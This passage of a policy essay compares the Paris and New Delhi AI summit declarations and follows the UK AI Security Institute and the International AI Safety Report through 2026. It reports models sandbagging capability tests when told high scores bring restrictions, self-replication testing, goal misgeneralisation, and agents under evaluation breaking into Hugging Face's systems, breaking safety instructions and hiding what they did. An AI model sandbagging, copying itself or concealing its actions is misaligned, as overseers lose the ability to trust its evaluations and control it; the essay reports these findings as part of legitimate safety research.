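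Others were glad of the change. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the declaration a "welcome shift" from "AI safety" rhetoric that had focused on existential threats. An article published by eTrade for all considered the summit a success, partly because it had moved the debate away from Bletchley's focus on risk. Torchio called Macron's wider ambitions commendable but considered the lack of any substantial safety commitment a real failure.

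The strongest argument for the Paris summit would be that it did more than Bletchley to address present harms. Its statement did cover subjects that the earlier summits had neglected, and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, welcomed the planned observatory on AI's energy use. But the commitments on these subjects were also thin. On work, the signatories promised little more than to improve knowledge through a network of observatories. A week before the summit, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the organisers were scaling back their ambitions on human rights, jobs and the environment. Claire Fernandez, head of the digital rights organisation EDRi, told MLex that the summit had "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment.

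The one risk the Paris declaration named was to information integrity. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the reference but found no concrete protective measures. The Bletchley signatories had already expressed concern about disinformation.

Bouverot has since defended a different measure of success. According to The American Bazaar, she thinks universal agreement among some 200 countries is unrealistic, so willing governments should start voluntary initiatives that others can join. By that standard, the public-interest platform launched in Paris matters more than the missing signatures. But the same argument could also have justified a small group of countries working on thresholds, and the summit did not start one.

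### New Delhi: a declaration without "risk"

In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host the summit. It argued for its agenda mainly on the grounds of access. The New Delhi Declaration begins with the idea that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026). Its endorsers also describe affordable connectivity and digital infrastructure as prerequisites for using AI at all. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Getting access to the leading models may well seem more pressing than rules on when to release them to a government whose citizens can barely use them.

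Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, had already touched on loss of control in his speech in Paris. He said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to their collective future. He meant this as a call to responsibility, but people who worry about loss of control doubt that humans will remain in charge of that future.

The ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press reports gave the number as 86 or 88. Russia and Ukraine are both on the ministry's list, as are Iran and Israel. India had delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures.

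| | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (early list) | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
| United States | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes |
| "catastrophic" or "severe" | 0 | 0 |
| "risk" | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 4 | 0 |
| "security" | 0 | 2 |
| "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

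Both texts are shorter than the Bletchley Declaration, which uses "risk" 18 times and "safety" 12 times, but the difference in length is far too small to explain why they use these words so much less.

The closest the endorsers come to the concerns of 2023 is half a sentence in the section on "Secure and Trusted AI". It resembles a sentence from Bletchley:

- **Bletchley, 2023:** deepening understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them" is "especially urgent".
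- **New Delhi, 2026:** "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The New Delhi sentence replaces "risks" with "security aspects", omits the actions, and calls deeper understanding "important" rather than "especially urgent". The Bletchley Declaration describes the dangers before referring to them as "these potential risks", whereas the New Delhi declaration does not explain which security aspects it means. The two sentences are similar, but there is no proof that one was based on the other. Diplomats often write about deepening their understanding, and no public draft or participant's account connects the two.

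Before the delegates arrived, the full sentence was already in a revised draft that EU officials received on 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). That draft contains neither "risk" nor "safety", and later changes mostly corrected grammar and spelling. If there was a dispute about whether to mention catastrophic risk, it must have ended before then.

*Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, said the declaration took a cautious tone on safety risks ranging from misinformation to "devastating new pathogens". These examples are the reporter's, and the declaration does not mention pathogens.

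### Why Washington and London could sign this time

On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the declaration, and the list of endorsers appeared the next day. This is less surprising given the wording of the New Delhi text, which does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance" or "United Nations". Those words cover most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. The endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives, and they promise to respect national sovereignty.

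Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The text supports her first point, since almost every initiative in it is explicitly voluntary. Her second point goes beyond the evidence, because China, France and the EU endorsed the same text, and governments could have many reasons to sign a declaration that requires so little of them.

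Britain's signature at New Delhi is harder to explain, given its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. It had objected that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, yet the New Delhi text mentions neither. The New Delhi endorsers do recognise "the importance of security in AI systems", which the Paris signatories did not, but this phrase refers to making the systems secure, not to the threats that AI might pose to a country.

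### The companies' commitments in New Delhi

The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading AI companies from India and abroad endorsed. According to Nolan, the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that researchers and officials can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their models better in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

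Both are useful, and the second could make models more reliable for a very large number of people. Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither includes a promise to define severe risks or hold back a dangerous model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, said it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied. He said that people in the corridors had discussed national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

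### After New Delhi

Some of the discussion of severe risks may now move to the United Nations. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to an independent scientific panel on AI under the UN, and by the end of the New Delhi summit the General Assembly had confirmed its 40 members, including Bengio. Speaking as a scientist, in words no government had to approve, he told UN News (2026) in July 2026 that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would "not cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users.

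Khaleej Times reported from New Delhi that the next AI summit will take place in Geneva in 2027, but gave no agenda. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the series to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN's work and other existing forums.

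## Two bodies that came out of Bletchley: the renamed UK institute and the International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also produced a lasting British research institute and a lasting international scientific report. Their staff and writers do not need dozens of governments to agree on their wording, so their work is a better guide than the summit statements to whether anyone kept studying the gravest risks.

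### From "Safety" to "Security"

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 with a remit ranging from social harms such as bias to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The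 institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

Those two statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much on bias. Kyle took that view, but the founding remit had included bias, so the remit did change, at least on paper. His department kept responsibility for bias, partly through a programme that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

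The announcement also left out a part of the remit that concerns AI systems escaping human control. Every example in it is a crime or an attack that somebody commits with AI, although the Bletchley signatories had named problems of control alongside misuse. Anyone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that Britain had dropped the subject of loss of control.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) corrected that impression in a written statement to Parliament, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves". He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that Britain must not ignore them and the institute would be "critical to this mission". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the warning almost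 word for word. He did not use "catastrophic" in either text, but he probably did not want to end work on loss of control, since he told Parliament that it was part of the institute's job.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different objection. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She argued that these models have their own security weaknesses, since an adversary might extract sensitive training data, and that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to their being used too early. She wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. She did not accuse the UK institute of abandoning catastrophic risk.

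Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". That is a fair reply to people who thought the institute had changed its purpose, but it does not address Khlaaf's worry about how thorough and independent the tests would be. The release also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, which works with the institute on evaluating AI.

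### The institute in late 2026

The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and says it develops and tests mitigations. Apart from the institute's name, the mission text contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it does not rank the risks. The institute has moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although its website still places it in its old department. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends cabinet.

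The institute has also studied risks other than misuse. In 2025, for example, it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on tasks that an AI system would have to complete to copy itself to new computers without help. Both models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other tasks. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report reprinted the results.

The best evidence that loss of control remains a priority is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors sent on 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and one of them, Liam Byrne, published the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding up development.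 They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

In the passage Burnham read out, the directors refer to "potentially significant consequences for harm". This is milder than the Bletchley wording, but it comes with an explanation of how the harm might arise.

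Burnham now wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the first of the compact's four principles is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Twenty-one months after it lost the word "safety" from its name, the institute has more influence over British policy on loss of control than the summits have had since Seoul.

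### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it, and AISI provides the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement earlier in 2023, became the chair. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was an interim report for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second came out in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit.

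A team of independent experts writes each edition. For the 2026 edition, specialists reviewed early drafts, and then companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior scientists and an advisory panel commented on a consolidated draft. Each participating government nominates one member of the panel. China has taken part throughout, although it did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

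The panel gives technical feedback only, and the writers have full discretion over the content. A diplomat could refuse to sign a summit statement until somebody removed a sentence they disliked, whereas a panel member can only ask for a change. In exchange, the writers can describe a danger as extreme but cannot recommend policies to address it, and governments have not committed to agreeing with the report.

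Ministers do control the forewords, and some follow the mood of the summits. In 2024, South Korea's science minister mentioned "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control". In January 2025, Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, insisted that there would be no adoption of AI "without safety". In a 2026 foreword, Narayan promised "security, opportunity and growth" and did not use the word "risk". By contrast, India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, although that month his government published a declaration containing neither "risk" nor "safety".

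### From "not necessarily catastrophic" to "extinction"

The scientists' language on loss of control became stronger between the first two editions, just as the summits were moving away from the subject.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
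| Severity of loss of control | "not necessarily catastrophic" | Some experts credit outcomes up to "extinction of humanity" | "potentially extreme severity"; extinction still mentioned |
| Likelihood | Debated | Three camps | Uncertain |

The interim report called these scenarios hypothetical and "not necessarily catastrophic", which leaves open that some could be. The International AI Safety Report, published eight months later, named the worst case. It also divided expert opinion into three camps: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who thought it modestly likely but worth attention because the stakes were so high.

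The 2026 International AI Safety Report still mentions extinction, but its summary of the debate includes only two camps, one that considers the scenarios implausible and one that considers them likely enough to deserve attention. It no longer has a separate category for people who think loss of control is the probable outcome. This may just be tighter editing, but it makes the range of opinion look narrower.

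In both full editions, the sentence about extinction describes what some experts believe and is not a finding that extinction is likely. The evidence for that belief is mostly theory and laboratory work. Even so, the sentence goes further than any summit statement has.

The 2026 edition also describes in much more detail how people might lose control of AI. An AI system would need the ability to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use that ability. People would also have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. A system that can rent cloud computers and run its own code has many more ways to do damage than a customer-service chatbot.

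The harmful tendency could arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. That mistake is harmless in a game, but a similar one could be serious in a system that runs part of a power grid.

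Other experiments raise doubts about the testing on which the Seoul commitments depend. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer who relied on such a result could wrongly conclude that a model was below the threshold. The International AI Safety Report adds that it is still hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mitigation becomes mandatory. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to solve much the same problem before the Paris summit.

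### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The project has had the same trouble. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He had to tell readers in an added note that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. The team published two shorter updates before the next edition, starting with the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) in October.

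The description of the dilemma is fair but incomplete, because it treats acting too early and acting too late as comparable mistakes. A government can usually repeal a bad rule, though not without some harm, whereas nobody could undo an extinction. But if the severity of the worst case were enough to justify a policy, it could justify almost any policy, however unlikely that case was. The rule against recommendations leaves governments to judge which mistake is worse.

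The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the dilemma to justify covering fewer subjects. It covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is most limited there. In support, it quotes the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier. It drops the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and leaves such broader concerns to others, including the UN's scientific panel on AI.

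This is a selective reading of the Declaration, which also covers bias and privacy, as the writers acknowledge. They did not apply the new limit very strictly, since the 2026 edition still covers jobs and adds a section on whether AI weakens people's ability to think for themselves. But the report dropped bias, among other subjects, and kept loss of control, as AISI had done a year earlier. Both bodies narrowed their work towards the risks that the summit statements had stopped mentioning.

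### Why the United States is missing

The United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce to the panel for the first full edition but did not back the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating nations, the same countries as before without the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

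The department did not explain the decision. The Trump administration may have objected to the report's content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects, as it had just done from the World Health Organization. But it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later the same month, so it was not avoiding every international text on AI. It also can't have been avoiding obligations, because the report contains none. These facts make an objection to the content somewhat more plausible.

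The effect on the text was probably small. Panel members have no veto, many of the writers work at American institutions, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. The loss is mainly political, because the government with the most power over the leading developers no longer backs the shared assessment of their products.

### What has changed since December 2025

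The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, and some of its statements about the limits of AI are already out of date. It reported that AI systems had shown only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour, in laboratories, and that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible".

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, examined the case in its first brief. In the panel's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the conditions listed in the February edition.

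People did stop the agents. The incident was not a loss of control as the February edition defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as is known, extremely costly. The panel's broader definition covers any situation in which humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Its members thought the immediate lesson was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as a reason for confidence.

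Bengio went further when he spoke for himself. Two days after the panel released its brief, he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admitted their products posed (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

The pace of improvement has also changed. The February edition reported that the length of task AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI has since found that the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026, and that it has shortened again with the strongest models released since. The two measures cover different kinds of task, so they are not strictly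 comparable. But doubling every seven months means slightly more than threefold growth in a year, and doubling every five months means more than fivefold growth.

The team does not appear to have published an update since February that takes account of any of this. For now the UN panel has the more recent assessment of loss of control, although in February the International AI Safety Report had expected the panel to concentrate on AI's broader effects on society.
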